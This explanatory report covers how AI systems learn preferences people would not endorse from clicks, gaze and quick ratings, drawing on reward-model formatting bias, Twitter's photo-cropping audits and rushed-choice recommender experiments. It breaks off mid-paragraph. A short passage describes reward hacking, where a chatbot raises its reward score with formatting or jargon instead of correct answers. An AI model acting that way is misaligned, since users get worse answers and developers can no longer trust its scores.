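# How AI systems that learn from implicit human signals acquire preferences people would not endorse

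## Implicit signals, reward models and endorsed preferences

Many AI systems learn what people want from what people do. Developers train social media feeds on clicks and viewing times, and have trained a photo cropper on recordings of where people looked. These are *implicit signals*, behaviour that provides evidence of a person's preferences even though the person did not intend it as a judgement. Chatbots learn partly from *quick ratings*, which are deliberate but hasty judgements such as a thumbs-up, a star score or a vote between two answers. Both can reflect an *unendorsed bias*, a systematic influence on behaviour that the person would reject on reflection. A system trained on these signals or ratings can learn the bias along with the preference.

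Film rental is an everyday example of behaviour that differs from people's considered views. *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) analysed 101,545 rentals by 4,474 customers of Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by post. In 2006 these customers paid a flat monthly fee, kept three films at home for as long as they liked, and queued their next choices online. Separate volunteers scored films by how far each was something a person *should* watch (a documentary, say) or *wants* to watch (an action film). The same customer kept "should" films longer than "want" films. Customers who rented a "should" film just before a "want" film were also more likely to return the two in reverse order, but this effect was small, with a 1.3% increase in the probability of a reversal from a baseline of 12%.

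A recommender trained on how fast the discs came back would offer such a customer more action films, while one trained on the queue would offer more documentaries. Both records show the same person's real choices, and the researchers did not ask customers which choice they stood by. One result does favour the queue, because the extra time customers kept the "should" films shrank as they gained experience. Milkman and colleagues took this as a sign that people were learning about their own impatience and curbing it.

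### A ladder of signals

It helps to sort signals by how much deliberation goes into them.

| Signal | What the person does | What the signal leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Rests the eyes on a spot, often for under a third of a second | Interest, alarm, or just where the item sat |
| Dwell time | Stays on an item | Enjoyment, confusion, or an empty chair |
| Click | Opens an item | Whether it was worth opening |
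| Reply | Writes something back | Agreement or anger |
| Quick rating | Gives a verdict within seconds | Which quality earned the verdict |
| Survey answer | Responds to a question about wants or values | Whether the answer would survive more thought |
| Reasoned judgement | Weighs the matter, with the relevant facts, and gives reasons | Whether further facts would change it |

This order is approximate. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025) uses four separate scales, from impulsive to deliberative, effortless to onerous, inferred to stated, and ambiguous to clear. The scales tend to correlate, since a person who fills out a long survey has usually thought about it, but a signal can rank high on one and low on another. The institute counts a short comment as impulsive and a long one as deliberative, so a comment's place in the order depends on its length.

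People sometimes give implicit signals on purpose. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 active users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Many skipped posts quickly, or clicked on them, in order to steer the feed. Such a click is closer to an instruction than to a reflex, but it looks like any other click in the platform's log.

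Engineers usually count a star rating or a thumbs-up as explicit feedback and navigation or dwell time as implicit, as *Improving Recommender Systems Beyond the Algorithm* (Schnabel, Bennett and Joachims, 2018) does. This report instead groups quick ratings with clicks, because people give them with so little thought. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from the logs of a Chinese AI assistant, describes pressing the dislike button as an immediate reaction to a bad answer, without explicit deliberation. The Knight-Georgetown Institute lists upvotes as stated preferences but also describes them as effortless and ambiguous.

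Hasty verdicts are also unstable. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and repeated the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The sample was small, but the weak votes were unreliable enough that the researchers left them out when testing models. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that annotators often have no prior opinion and form one on the spot from cues in the question. In two datasets of human feedback, they found that the inconsistency leaned in particular directions, so it did not simply cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether content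 was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

### Why developers rely on them

The main attraction of implicit signals is their quantity, since everyone who uses a product produces them and few people volunteer an opinion. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined about 36,000 turns of conversation between 372 professional developers and a coding assistant inside Google. The developers pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of those turns, or 0.6%. Automatic sentiment analysis of the developers' next messages found a positive or negative signal in about 8% of turns. Hong and colleagues report an even wider gap. Across 40,000 chat sessions, they counted 65 dislikes, against 10,337 cases of a user repeating a question and 4,773 of a user rephrasing one.

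Commercial interest also matters. *Compass* (2026), a paper on social media feeds, notes that feeds built from clicks, watch time and likes keep users for longer than chronological feeds do. These are forms of *engagement*, the measured activity of users on a platform, and a platform that sells advertising has reason to want more of it whether or not users approve. Young adults who took part in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) suspected that engagement metrics persist because they suit the platforms' incentives, not because they reflect users' values. This is the participants' interpretation, and confirming it would require evidence from inside the companies.

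### Clicks and position

*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) is an early and careful test of what clicks mean in web search. The researchers asked Cornell students to answer ten questions using Google and recorded their eye movements. The students looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked on the first far more. This could have been because Google's first result is usually the better one. To check, the researchers ran a second round in which they swapped the top two results for some students and reversed the whole list for others, without any of the students suspecting it. Other people judged how relevant each result looked.

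The useful cases are those in which a student clicked only one of the top two results. In Google's normal order, when the judges considered the first result more relevant, students clicked it 19 times out of 20. When the judges considered the second more relevant, students clicked it only 2 times out of 7. After the swap, students still clicked a more relevant result in second place only 7 times out of 17. The counts are small, but the gap between 19 in 20 and 2 in 7 is too wide to attribute to chance. Joachims and colleagues concluded that clicks are "informative but biased" because students responded to relevance but also trusted whatever Google had placed at the top.

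They then showed how to recover much of the information. If a student skips the second result and clicks on the third, it is reasonable to infer that the third looked better, because people mostly read downwards and the student passed over the second. Preferences inferred by this rule agreed with a human judge 80.8% of the time, not far below the 89.5% agreement between two judges. This method depends on a log that records the position of every link, which makes the source of the bias visible, and on users with a goal against which anyone can check a result, such as finding the tallest mountain in New York. Neither condition holds for a person scrolling through a feed, because the log doesn't record their weakness for flattery or outrage and they have no such goal.

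### Revealed, stated and endorsed preferences

Economists have long studied the gap between what people choose and what they want. A *revealed preference* is the preference an observer infers from a person's choices or actions. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) contrasts it with a normative preference, which represents the person's actual interests. The paper names five conditions under which the two are likely to differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose costs and benefits fall at different times.

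The starkest figures come from passive choices. At four American companies, 25% to 43% of new employees had joined the retirement savings plan six months after hire when they had to sign up for it. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, 86% to 96% were in the plan. A system that took enrollment as a direct sign of preference would infer that most employees disliked saving under the first arrangement and liked it under the second.

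A person can reveal opposite preferences at different times even if their tastes stay the same. Suppose a task takes 4 units of effort on the day it is done and brings 6 units of benefit the day after, and suppose a person gives anything in the future half the weight of anything in the present. A week ahead, the effort and the benefit are both in the future, so the task is worth −2 + 3 = +1 and the person plans to do it. On the day itself, the effort counts in full and the benefit still counts half, so the task is worth −4 + 3 = −1 and the person puts it off. Milkman and colleagues give the same explanation for the documentary that stays on the shelf.

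A *stated preference* is what a person says they want when asked. It can be wrong because people forget, misjudge themselves or give the respectable answer. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), a study of personalised news, found that the category users clicked most often was among their stated interests for 77% of 698 users. With shuffled lists of interests, the figure would have been 62%. The stated interests were therefore informative, but less so than the 77% suggests, and they missed much of the variety in what people went on to read.

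An *endorsed preference* is one that a person stands by after informed reflection. A stated preference is evidence of an endorsed one, but not proof, because people may answer surveys as carelessly as they scroll. An endorsed preference also differs slightly from what economists call a normative preference, because people can knowingly stand by choices that are bad for them. Philosophers disagree about what makes a preference a person's own, and mathematicians have studied how far behaviour alone can reveal preferences. This working definition is still enough to determine what would count as evidence.

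Writers on recommender systems and chatbots often explain the gap between what people do and what they endorse by distinguishing fast thinking from slow thinking. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* defends a version of this idea in which rapid, automatic processes supply a default answer that stands unless slower reasoning intervenes. This is a serviceable but simplified account of why a click differs from a considered judgement. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* criticises the common assumption that each kind of thinking produces answers the other cannot. The experiments that *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* reviews support this criticism. Time pressure and mental load make analytical answers only slightly less frequent, and most people who give an analytical answer after reconsidering had already given it at first. These experiments concern reasoning problems, not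 tastes, but they still count against treating speed as proof of bias. A fast reaction may match what the person would say after an hour's thought, so someone has to check whether it does.

### How a reward model turns choices into a score

A *reward model* is a model that developers train to predict which outputs people prefer. Training starts from comparisons. A person sees a question and two answers, A and B, and picks one. The reward model, usually a language model modified to output a single number, assigns a score r to each answer. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical formula for paired comparisons, converts the two scores into a probability:

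P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the scores are equal, the probability that A wins is 50%. If A leads by 1 point, it is 73%, and if A leads by 2 points, it is 88%. The training procedure then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the winning answer. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 0.13 if it was 88%. The procedure adjusts the model to lower the penalty and repeats this over many thousands of comparisons.

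The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 points to every answer's score would change nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, therefore describes the reward model as a proxy that developers fit to comparisons, not an absolute measure. Developers still use the score as a target, either by training a second model to produce high-scoring outputs or by generating many outputs and keeping the highest-scoring one. This can lead to *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without improving what the score was meant to measure.

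The comparisons themselves are the weak point. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a vote records which answer won but not why. If winning answers often share a polite tone or a lot of detail, training may raise the value of those traits everywhere. Voters may also have poor reasons for their choices. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

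### A worked example

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train many leading open reward models. When only one of the two answers used list formatting, annotators had picked it 65.5% of the time. Suppose the lists merely looked tidy and added nothing else. The Bradley–Terry formula then fits the votes best if a list adds ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64 points, to an answer's score.

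Suppose also that the voters were in a hurry and rarely checked facts, so when two answers had the same format, the correct one beat the wrong one only 60% of the time. A correct answer then gets a bonus of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points. If the two bonuses add up, the scores are as follows.

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Wrong, in prose | 0 |
| Correct, in prose | 0.41 |
| Wrong, as a list | 0.64 |
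| Correct, as a list | 1.05 |

The wrong answer in list form now scores higher than the correct answer in prose, so a chatbot trained on this score gains more by adding bullet points than by getting the answer right. Selecting answers by score also exaggerates the voters' preference for lists. Voters chose the list about two times in three, but a system that always keeps the higher-scoring of two otherwise equal answers will choose the list every time.

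A reward model can also learn to reward a feature that no voter cares about. Suppose voters ignore formatting and pick the correct answer 85% of the time, but the correct answer is the list in four pairs out of five. Lists then win 71% of the votes. A reward model that can recognise a list but cannot check the facts will give lists a bonus of 0.90 points. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* describes the same failure in mathematics, where a reward model has difficulty verifying a solution and relies on how detailed it looks.

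In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) formally separate these two routes. An irrelevant feature may predict the winner directly, or it may correlate with real quality and be rewarded in its place. Both problems come from the distribution of the data, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not remove them. In the first example, a million more votes would only give a more precise estimate of the bonus of 0.64. The paper's solution is to add pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the irrelevant feature, with each side winning half the time, which pulls the bonus towards zero. But someone must first decide that the feature is irrelevant, and they cannot determine this from the votes.

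### Three questions for every case

To say that a system acquired a preference people would not endorse is to make three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. *Did the signal carry a bias?* Showing this takes a comparison with something outside the signal, such as the relevance judgements that Joachims and colleagues set beside their clicks.
2. *Did the bias pass into the model?* Developers may filter or correct their data, so a biased signal does not guarantee a biased system. Someone has to test the model itself, ideally with pairs of inputs that differ only in the suspect feature.
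3. *Do the people concerned reject it?* The best evidence comes from asking the same people, once they know what the system learned from them. The opinions of other people are weaker evidence, and a researcher's own distaste is weaker still.

The search experiment answers the first question well. It doesn't answer the second, because the researchers did not train a search engine on the raw clicks. It supports only an inference about the third, since the students presumably wanted the more relevant page, but five other people decided which page that was.

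The votes leaned towards lists, and when Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers so that they differed mainly in structure, the models they tested preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time. Human judges who saw such pairs mostly agreed with the reward models, which went against the majority view in only about 15% of cases. For vague answers and needless jargon, the reward models went against the majority more than half the time. So people would probably reject the preference for jargon and vagueness, but they might endorse the preference for lists.

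## Eye-tracking data and Twitter's photo cropping

In 2018 Twitter (now X) began using predicted glances, which are among the least deliberate human signals, to decide which part of a photo to show in people's timelines. Timeline previews had fixed proportions, so software had to choose what to cut off. Twitter's *Smart Auto Cropping of Images* reports that the company's previous tool, a face detector, often missed faces or found them where there were none, and that the preview showed the middle of the picture when no face was found. The replacement used *saliency*, a prediction of how strongly each region of an image draws the eye.

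### How the cropper worked

Researchers measure saliency by showing volunteers photos, usually with no task except to look, and recording their fixations, the points where their eyes come to rest. A model then learns to predict fixations on new photos. Twitter started from *DeepGaze II* (Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge, 2016), a model built in two parts. The first is VGG-19, a neural network already trained to recognise objects, which converts a photo into a stack of maps, each marking where some visual pattern occurs. The second is a much smaller network that learns which combinations of patterns attract the eye and scores each point accordingly. A last step raises the scores near the centre, where people tend to look anyway, and turns all the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 across the image.

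Only the small network learned from viewers. It trained first on SALICON, which has 10,000 images that online workers explored with a mouse as a substitute for eye tracking, and then on MIT1003, which has 1,003 images with recorded eye movements. Other viewers' fixations help predict where a person will look, beyond the general tendency to look at the centre of an image. DeepGaze II captured 87% of that additional information.

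DeepGaze II was also too slow for a site that received millions of images a day. *Faster Gaze Prediction With Dense Networks and Fisher Pruning* (Theis, Korshunova and colleagues, 2018) describes how Twitter's engineers shrank it. They trained ten copies of DeepGaze II, averaged their predictions for the SALICON images, and trained a smaller network to imitate the average. Training gave 90% of the weight to this imitation and 10% to real fixations from MIT1003. The engineers then deleted the parts of the network that used a lot of computation but added little accuracy. The smaller network ran about ten times as fast and did as well on CAT2000, a third public gaze dataset.

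*Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) describes how the software then cropped each photo. The model scored every point on a grid. If the left and right halves scored almost alike, the software cropped to the centre. Otherwise, it kept the highest-scoring point in the frame and trimmed either the width or the height to fit. The second-highest point had no influence on the crop, even if it lay on another person's face and scored nearly as well.

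### The complaints and the audit

In September 2020, a Canadian student, Colin Madland, noticed that Twitter's previews of a photo of him and a darker-skinned colleague kept showing his face, as Wired's *Twitter's Photo Crop Algorithm Favors White Faces and Women* (2021) recounts. Other users ran tests with very tall images that had a face at each end. The best-known test paired Barack Obama with Senator Mitch McConnell, and the preview showed McConnell regardless of their positions, according to *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023). A complaint about gender in January 2019 had gained less attention.

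Twitter replied in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) that its tests before launch had shown no racial or gender bias. For each pair of groups, the company had run 200 trials, each combining one face from each group in a single image, and counted which face contained the point the model scored highest. With 200 trials, the margin of error was about 7 percentage points either way, so the test could easily miss a moderate gap.

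The audit by Yee and colleagues, all Twitter employees, was much larger. They took photos of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database that also records gender and ethnicity, and kept four groups: 621 Black women, 1,348 Black men, 213 white women and 606 white men. For each of the six pairings of groups, they drew one photo at random from each group, joined the two side by side, and recorded which photo contained the point the model scored highest. They repeated this 10,000 times for each pairing.

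Their yardstick was *demographic parity*, under which each group should win about equally often. The model fails the test for group a against group b if

P(highest point on the person from a) / P(highest point on the person from b) ≤ 1 − ε

where ε is the amount of slack the auditor allows. Women won 58% of the time against men, which Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports as an 8% difference from parity. The ratio for men is 42/58, or 0.72. White people won 54% of the time against Black people, a 4% difference and a ratio of 0.85. With a slack of 0.2, the gender gap would fail the test and the racial gap would pass, so the verdict depends on a number that someone has to choose. The gender result also corrected an impression from the complaints, since users had reported cases of men winning over women.

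The racial gap was wider among women (7%) than among men (2%). Prabhu, who had tested the cropper during the 2020 controversy, then repeated the comparison with Whaley and Birhane on more uniform photos. *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms* used portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose volunteers posed with neutral expressions under controlled lighting and stated their own race and gender. The researchers placed two portraits at the ends of a tall image, as in the Obama–McConnell test, with a white panel between them. They made 500 such images per pairing and also ran them through Apple's cropping model, which was trained on eye movements too.

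| Pairing | Celebrity photos, Twitter's model | Chicago portraits, Twitter's model | Chicago portraits, Apple's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| White woman over Black man | 64% | 90% | 22% |
| White woman over white man | 62% | 70% | 37% |
| White woman over Black woman | 57% | 82% | 21% |
| White man over Black man | 52% | 59% | 27% |

The two tests of Twitter's model found every gap in the table in the same direction, but the sizes differed. Yee and colleagues give a margin of error of one percentage point, but this covers only random variation in which pairs were drawn. Each of the 213 photos of white women appeared about 47 times in each comparison, and a different 213 photos could have moved the result by more than a point. Prabhu and colleagues warn that changing the background shade, lighting or proportions of the same images could greatly change their own percentages.

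### Crops centred on women's bodies

Users had also complained that previews showed women's chests or legs and cut off their heads. To test this, Yee and colleagues sampled 100 photos of men and 100 of women, all with more than one salient region and tall enough that they were likely to show a whole body. For each gender, at most 3 of the 100 crops missed the head, and those focused on things such as jersey numbers and badges. The researchers also found no sign of the problem in ten more photos per gender, chosen because they showed bare skin.

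Prabhu and colleagues found a very different rate in 336 photos of women at red-carpet events, where the backdrop is a wall of logos. Twitter's cropper centred the preview on the woman's body in 138 of them (41%), and the rate ranged from 19% to 79% across events. The highest-scoring point was often on a sponsor's logo or a piece of jewellery or clothing, and the crop showed whatever part of the woman was next to it.

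The two results are compatible. Body-centred crops were rare in ordinary celebrity photos and common in photos taken in front of logos, and lettering was a main cause in both sets. Neither result supports the suspicion that the model learned to favour bodies from viewers' sexual interest. The red-carpet test included no men, so it can't show whether the fault affected women more. A woman whose head was cropped out of a photo would probably find the crop demeaning whatever the cause, as Yee and colleagues also point out.

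### Age, weight, skin tone and class

In August 2021 Twitter released the model and its cropping code to outsiders and offered prizes for finding harms, calling the contest an algorithmic bias bounty. The winner, Kulynych, a graduate student at the Swiss university EPFL, generated artificial faces and altered them one trait at a time, according to TechSpot's *Twitter's image crop algorithm prefers younger, lighter, more feminine faces, study finds*. Altering one trait at a time isolates causes better than comparing photos of different people, who also differ in dress, pose and background.

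*Could bug bounties help find biased algorithms* reports that the score rose with lighter, warmer or higher-contrast skin in 37% of cases, with more feminine features in 25%, and with a younger or a slimmer face in 18% each. These percentages are not comparable with the audit's, where 50% meant parity. The 18% for younger faces indicates a preference for youth only if making the face older raised the score less often. Kulynych also said that entrants needed more time to produce high-quality work.

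According to Hi-Network's *Twitter algorithmic bias bounty challenge unveils age language and skin tone issues*, the second-placed entry found that in photos of several people the highest-scoring point almost never fell on someone with white hair. This result, from a different kind of test, fits Kulynych's finding on age. 9to5Mac lists other prize-winners, including one that found crops favoured Latin script over Arabic and another that found they favoured emoji with light skin.

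In *The Rich the Poor and the Attractive*, Anita Verő of Cambridge University used the code from the same challenge to look for class bias. The photos came from Dollar Street, a project that has documented the belongings of families at different incomes in 50 countries. Within each of 31 subjects, such as floors or toothbrushes, Verő paired photos from the poorest quarter of households with photos from the richest quarter and ran them through the cropper. Each subject had 300 to 411 photos, so each quarter held roughly 75 to 100.

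Verő had expected the model to favour richer homes, which would have looked like *status bias*, the favouring of people or things for signs of wealth or rank. The results were mixed. The highest-scoring point tended to fall on the expensive version of small objects such as soap, spices, books and detergent, but on the cheap version of ceilings, floors, walls and wardrobes. From looking at the score maps, Verő guesses that the model gives high scores to clutter, shine and logos, and that poorer rooms are more cluttered while richer households own shinier, branded goods. Verő calls the findings preliminary, but they still count against the view that the cropper has a general status bias.

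Of these studies, Twitter's audit gives the strongest evidence on whether race and gender gaps existed, because it is large and anyone can rerun its code. The Chicago portraits come next, since they control for more, but the result depends on an odd image format. Kulynych's test has the best design for finding which trait matters, though it was done quickly and used artificial faces. The class report is weaker because it has few photos per subject and doesn't separate wealth from clutter. The viral tweets are the weakest evidence of a pattern, since people share the striking cases, but the other studies might not have been done without them.

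### Where the bias came from

It remains unknown whether the gaze data carried a racial bias. The model may have learned to favor white faces because people look at them longer. Testing this would mean finding photos with several faces in the gaze datasets and checking which faces viewers looked at. Yee and colleagues did not do this, and Wired noted the lack of any analysis of the training data.

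Apple's model is evidence that gaze data does not always teach a model to favour white faces. Like Twitter's, it was trained on eye movements, yet on the same images its highest-scoring point fell on the Black face most of the time. The two companies' data and networks differed, and either difference could explain the opposite result.

The gaze explanation works better for logos, because people look at lettering. Viewers in the DeepGaze II experiments fixated on the signs above shops and on a bakery's window logo that the model missed. But Apple's gaze-trained model focused on the face in all 336 red-carpet photos, so learning from gaze does not necessarily lead to logo-centred crops.

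The choice of viewers may also have mattered. A panel of mostly white viewers might have looked more at white faces because of *own-group bias*, the favouring of one's own race, sex or other group. *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge, 2025) found that models lose around 40% of their performance when they are applied to a gaze dataset other than the one they trained on, and that biases specific to each dataset account for close to 60% of this gap. However, the datasets also differ in equipment and setting. SALICON's participants, for example, were online workers using a mouse, while other datasets recorded volunteers with an eye tracker. The results therefore show that models learn the biases of their datasets, but not that the viewers' race or sex contributed to those biases.

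Image contrast has more direct support. Yee and colleagues suggested that light skin stands out against the dark backgrounds common in the celebrity photos, and that dark eyes stand out on light skin. In one variant of the audit, they scored each photo separately and compared the two peak scores. White men's advantage over Black men reversed and white women's advantage over Black women shrank, while the gap between women and men stayed. So the racial gap depended partly on what else was in the image. This comparison is imperfect, because if the scores within each image add up to a fixed total, a face on a plain background gets a larger share. Dark backgrounds can't be the whole explanation, because white women won by more in the Chicago test, where a large white panel separated the portraits, than in the celebrity photos. Contrast within the face could still have played a part there.

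The object-recognition network could have contributed too. Such networks learn from ImageNet, whose photos come mostly from Western and wealthy countries, as Yee and colleagues point out. If the network represents white faces in finer detail, those faces could score higher even if every viewer had looked at all faces equally. Nobody has measured this for Twitter's cropper. *Future research directions*, a list of questions the outside auditors had no time to pursue, proposes starting from networks trained on blurred faces or on no faces, and checking whether shrinking the model changed its behaviour.

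### From a small difference to an all-or-nothing crop

The remaining cause is the cropping rule. Suppose a photo shows two people, and the highest score on one face is 0.0102 while the highest on the other is 0.0100. As a forecast of where people look, this is nearly a tie. A rule that picked between the two points in proportion to their scores would choose the first face 50.5% of the time, but Twitter's rule always picked the highest score, so it would choose the first face every time. Yee and colleagues call this *argmax bias*, after the mathematical term for the input that gives the highest value.

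Across many photos, how often a difference in average scores favors white faces depends on how much scores vary for other reasons. If scores within each group follow a bell curve, and the average for white faces is higher by one seventh of a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread), a random white face outscores a random Black face 54% of the time, the same rate as in the audit. If the difference in averages stayed the same but the spread were smaller, the white face would score higher more often.

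| Spread of scores within each group | How often the white face wins |
|---|---|
| As in the first example | 54% |
| One fifth as large | 69% |
| One tenth as large | 84% |
| None | 100% |

Standardised portraits vary less than celebrity snapshots, which may partly explain why the Chicago test produced wider gaps. If so, a wide gap in wins doesn't prove a wide gap in attention. The cropping rule can't create a bias between groups, because if their scores had the same average and spread, each group would win half the time. It turns any bias already in the scores, whether from gaze, contrast or the pretrained network, into a decision about who is cropped out of the preview. Other systems magnify small tendencies by averaging over many users, but this rule could do so with a single photo.

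Yee and colleagues considered alternatives to cropping around the highest-scoring point. Choosing a point at random in proportion to its score would spread the risk of being cropped out more evenly, but the same photo would get different crops at different times, and some crops would center on something dull. Averaging the top points would give more consistent crops, but if a photo had one person on each side, the crop could center on the empty space between them.

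### Why Twitter gave the choice back

A better rule or a rebalanced model could have brought the win rates to 50%, but Yee and colleagues argued that this would not have been enough, because the meaning of a crop depends on what the photo is about. Cutting a darker-skinned person out of a picture of two software engineers does a different kind of harm from showing only the darker-skinned person in a picture of two criminals, but a parity test counts each as one result. They also rejected the assumption that every photo has a best crop that eye-tracking data can reveal. The cropper had no information about why someone had posted a photo.

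Twitter accepted this and concluded that how to crop an image is "a decision best made by people". In March 2021 it began testing full-size display of photos with standard proportions, and a preview of how a post would look. In May, after feedback it described as positive, it extended the change to everyone on its phone apps. Wired reported that Twitter kept using the saliency model for a while on its website, for posts with several images and for thumbnails.

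The case is fairly good evidence that people rejected what the system had learned. Users saw the crops, understood them and objected without a researcher pointing out the problem. But the objectors were self-selected, and they were not the people whose eye and mouse movements had trained the model. Nobody asked those volunteers whether they would want their glances used to decide who stayed in a stranger's photo.

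Twitter's description of its cropping method shifted within its 2018 announcement. Twitter first defined a salient region as one a person "is likely to look at". A few sentences later, it said the model predicts "what people might want to look at", and then that the crop centres on the most interesting region. Eye-tracking data can support only the first description. A viewer may look at a sponsor's logo because it is bright, or because it has words on it and reading is automatic. People's eyes do go to lettering, but in the red-carpet photos it is hard to imagine a guest, photographer or fan who wanted the logo in the preview instead of the woman's face.

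## Rushed choices and the ranking of friends' posts on Facebook

In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested whether the choices people make in a hurry carry a racial bias. Nobody ran such a test on the glances used to train Twitter's cropper. The researchers hypothesised that people favour their own group more when they act without much thought. If so, a system trained on hasty clicks would learn more favouritism than its users would show if they took their time. The researchers tested this in online experiments about films, where they controlled both how rushed people were and the algorithm, and then looked for the same pattern on Facebook.

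The idea comes from older research on prejudice. The team's conference slides, *Human Connections and Algorithmic Biases*, describe a 1974 experiment in which white volunteers interviewed Black and white "job applicants". Researchers measured how far away the interviewers sat, how much eye contact they made and how long the interviews lasted. The interviewers' behaviour showed more racial bias than their stated attitudes. Lingering on one friend's post and scrolling past another's could be the online equivalent.

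### A model of hasty clicks

Agan and colleagues start from a formula for the chance that a person clicks on an item:

P(click) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u(1 − b·g)))

Here u is the item's utility, meaning how much the person would get out of it. The term g is 1 if the item comes from someone outside the person's group and 0 otherwise. The bias b is the share of the utility that the person overlooks when the item comes from an outsider. By assumption, b is larger in fast settings than in slow ones.

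Suppose a friend from the user's own group writes a post with a utility of 1, and a friend from another group writes one with a utility of 1.3. Suppose also that b is 0.1 when the user takes their time and 0.4 when they hurry.

| Post | Utility after the discount | Chance of a click |
|---|---|---|
| Own-group friend | 1.00 | 73% |
| Other-group friend, no bias | 1.30 | 79% |
| Other-group friend, unhurried user | 1.17 | 76% |
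| Other-group friend, hurried user | 0.78 | 69% |

An algorithm that ranks posts by click rate would put the better post first if it learned from unhurried clicks but second if it learned from hurried ones, even though the user's tastes are the same.

The formula gives the wrong result when people are more likely to skip an item than to click on it, because u is then negative and the discount moves it towards zero. For example, an item with a utility of −1.5 has an 18% chance of a click, and a bias of 0.4 would raise this to 29%. Under the formula, hurried people would therefore favour outsiders. Most items in a feed probably have negative utilities, and so did the films in the experiments, where participants chose fewer than one in five of those they saw. Subtracting a fixed penalty from u instead would solve the problem, and the rest of the argument would still hold.

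The model also needs a definition of what people really want. Agan and colleagues use deliberate choices, though they concede that nobody can know a person's true preferences for certain. Deliberate choices may contain prejudice too, but the paper is about the extra prejudice that comes from haste.

### Choosing films against the clock

In the first experiment, 981 Americans picked four films from a list of 42, knowing that they would get a link to watch one of their choices. The films appeared three at a time, each with a real review and a recommender's name. The researchers chose names that signalled race and gender, such as Meredith H. or Jamal F., and assigned them to the films at random. Any consistent preference for certain names therefore had to come from the names rather than the quality of the films.

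The researchers also randomly assigned each participant to a rushed or an unhurried condition. They gave the rushed group five minutes, warned them that this was not much time, and showed them a clock counting down in milliseconds. They gave the unhurried group 15 minutes and told them this was plenty. The rushed group took 3.8 minutes on average and the unhurried group took 5.7, so few people can have needed the extra time. The groups differed mainly in how much pressure they felt, and one participant called the timer "kind of scary".

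Participants were more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group, by 1.4 percentage points when unhurried and 3.1 points when rushed. The paper's regression table has slightly different figures, 0.9 and 3.0 points. In that table, rushing hardly affected how often people chose films recommended by their own group (19.1% unhurried, 19.4% rushed), but it cut the rate for other groups from 18.2% to 16.4%. This fits the model, in which haste puts recommenders from other groups at a disadvantage. The difference between the two gaps, about 2 points, is the main test of the hypothesis, and it is only just large enough to distinguish from chance.

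The second experiment did not repeat the result. The researchers recruited 753 white men, to make it easier to define each participant's own group. The own-group advantage was 0.8 points without the time pressure and 0.5 points with it, and neither was statistically significant. However, the researchers counted a recommender as own-group if they shared either the participant's race or his gender. This left only women with Black or Hispanic names as outsiders, and they made about 15% of the recommendations. With so few, the estimates were imprecise, and the true gaps could have been as large as 2.5 and 2.2 points, respectively.

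So the second experiment neither confirms the effect of rushing nor rules it out. Weighting the two experiments by their precision gives a combined effect of 1.1 points, with a margin of error of 1.5. Rushing may well increase people's own-group bias, but these experiments don't establish that it does.

### What the algorithms learned

Agan and colleagues then trained a separate recommender on the choices from each condition, using a random forest, a standard method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its ten inputs included the film's rating, whether it belonged to the user's favourite genre, and the race and gender of both the user and the recommender. Each algorithm learned from 70% of the people in its condition. Both algorithms then ranked films for the same remaining participants, so any difference between the rankings had to come from the training data.

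| Experiment | Training choices | Own-group advantage in people's choices | Own-group advantage in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Unhurried | 1.4 points | About 1 place |
| First | Rushed | 3.1 points | 2.7 places |
| Second | Unhurried | 0.8 points (not significant) | 1.9 places |
| Second | Rushed | 0.5 points (not significant) | 3.3 places |

All four algorithms favoured the user's own group, and in each experiment the one trained on rushed choices favoured it more. Commercial systems rarely use race as an input, but Agan and colleagues point out that these systems can often infer it from other data, such as location or language.

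The second experiment is the surprising one because a gap too small to detect in people's choices became clear in the ranking. This happened because the algorithm averages over many choices. Many things affect whether someone picks a film, and the algorithm has data on only a few of them. Suppose, as in the paper's simulation, that coming from the user's own group adds 0.01 to a film's chance of a click. Features the algorithm has data on, such as genre, typically raise or lower that chance by 0.01. Everything else, such as a phrase in the review or the person's mood, changes it by 0.05.

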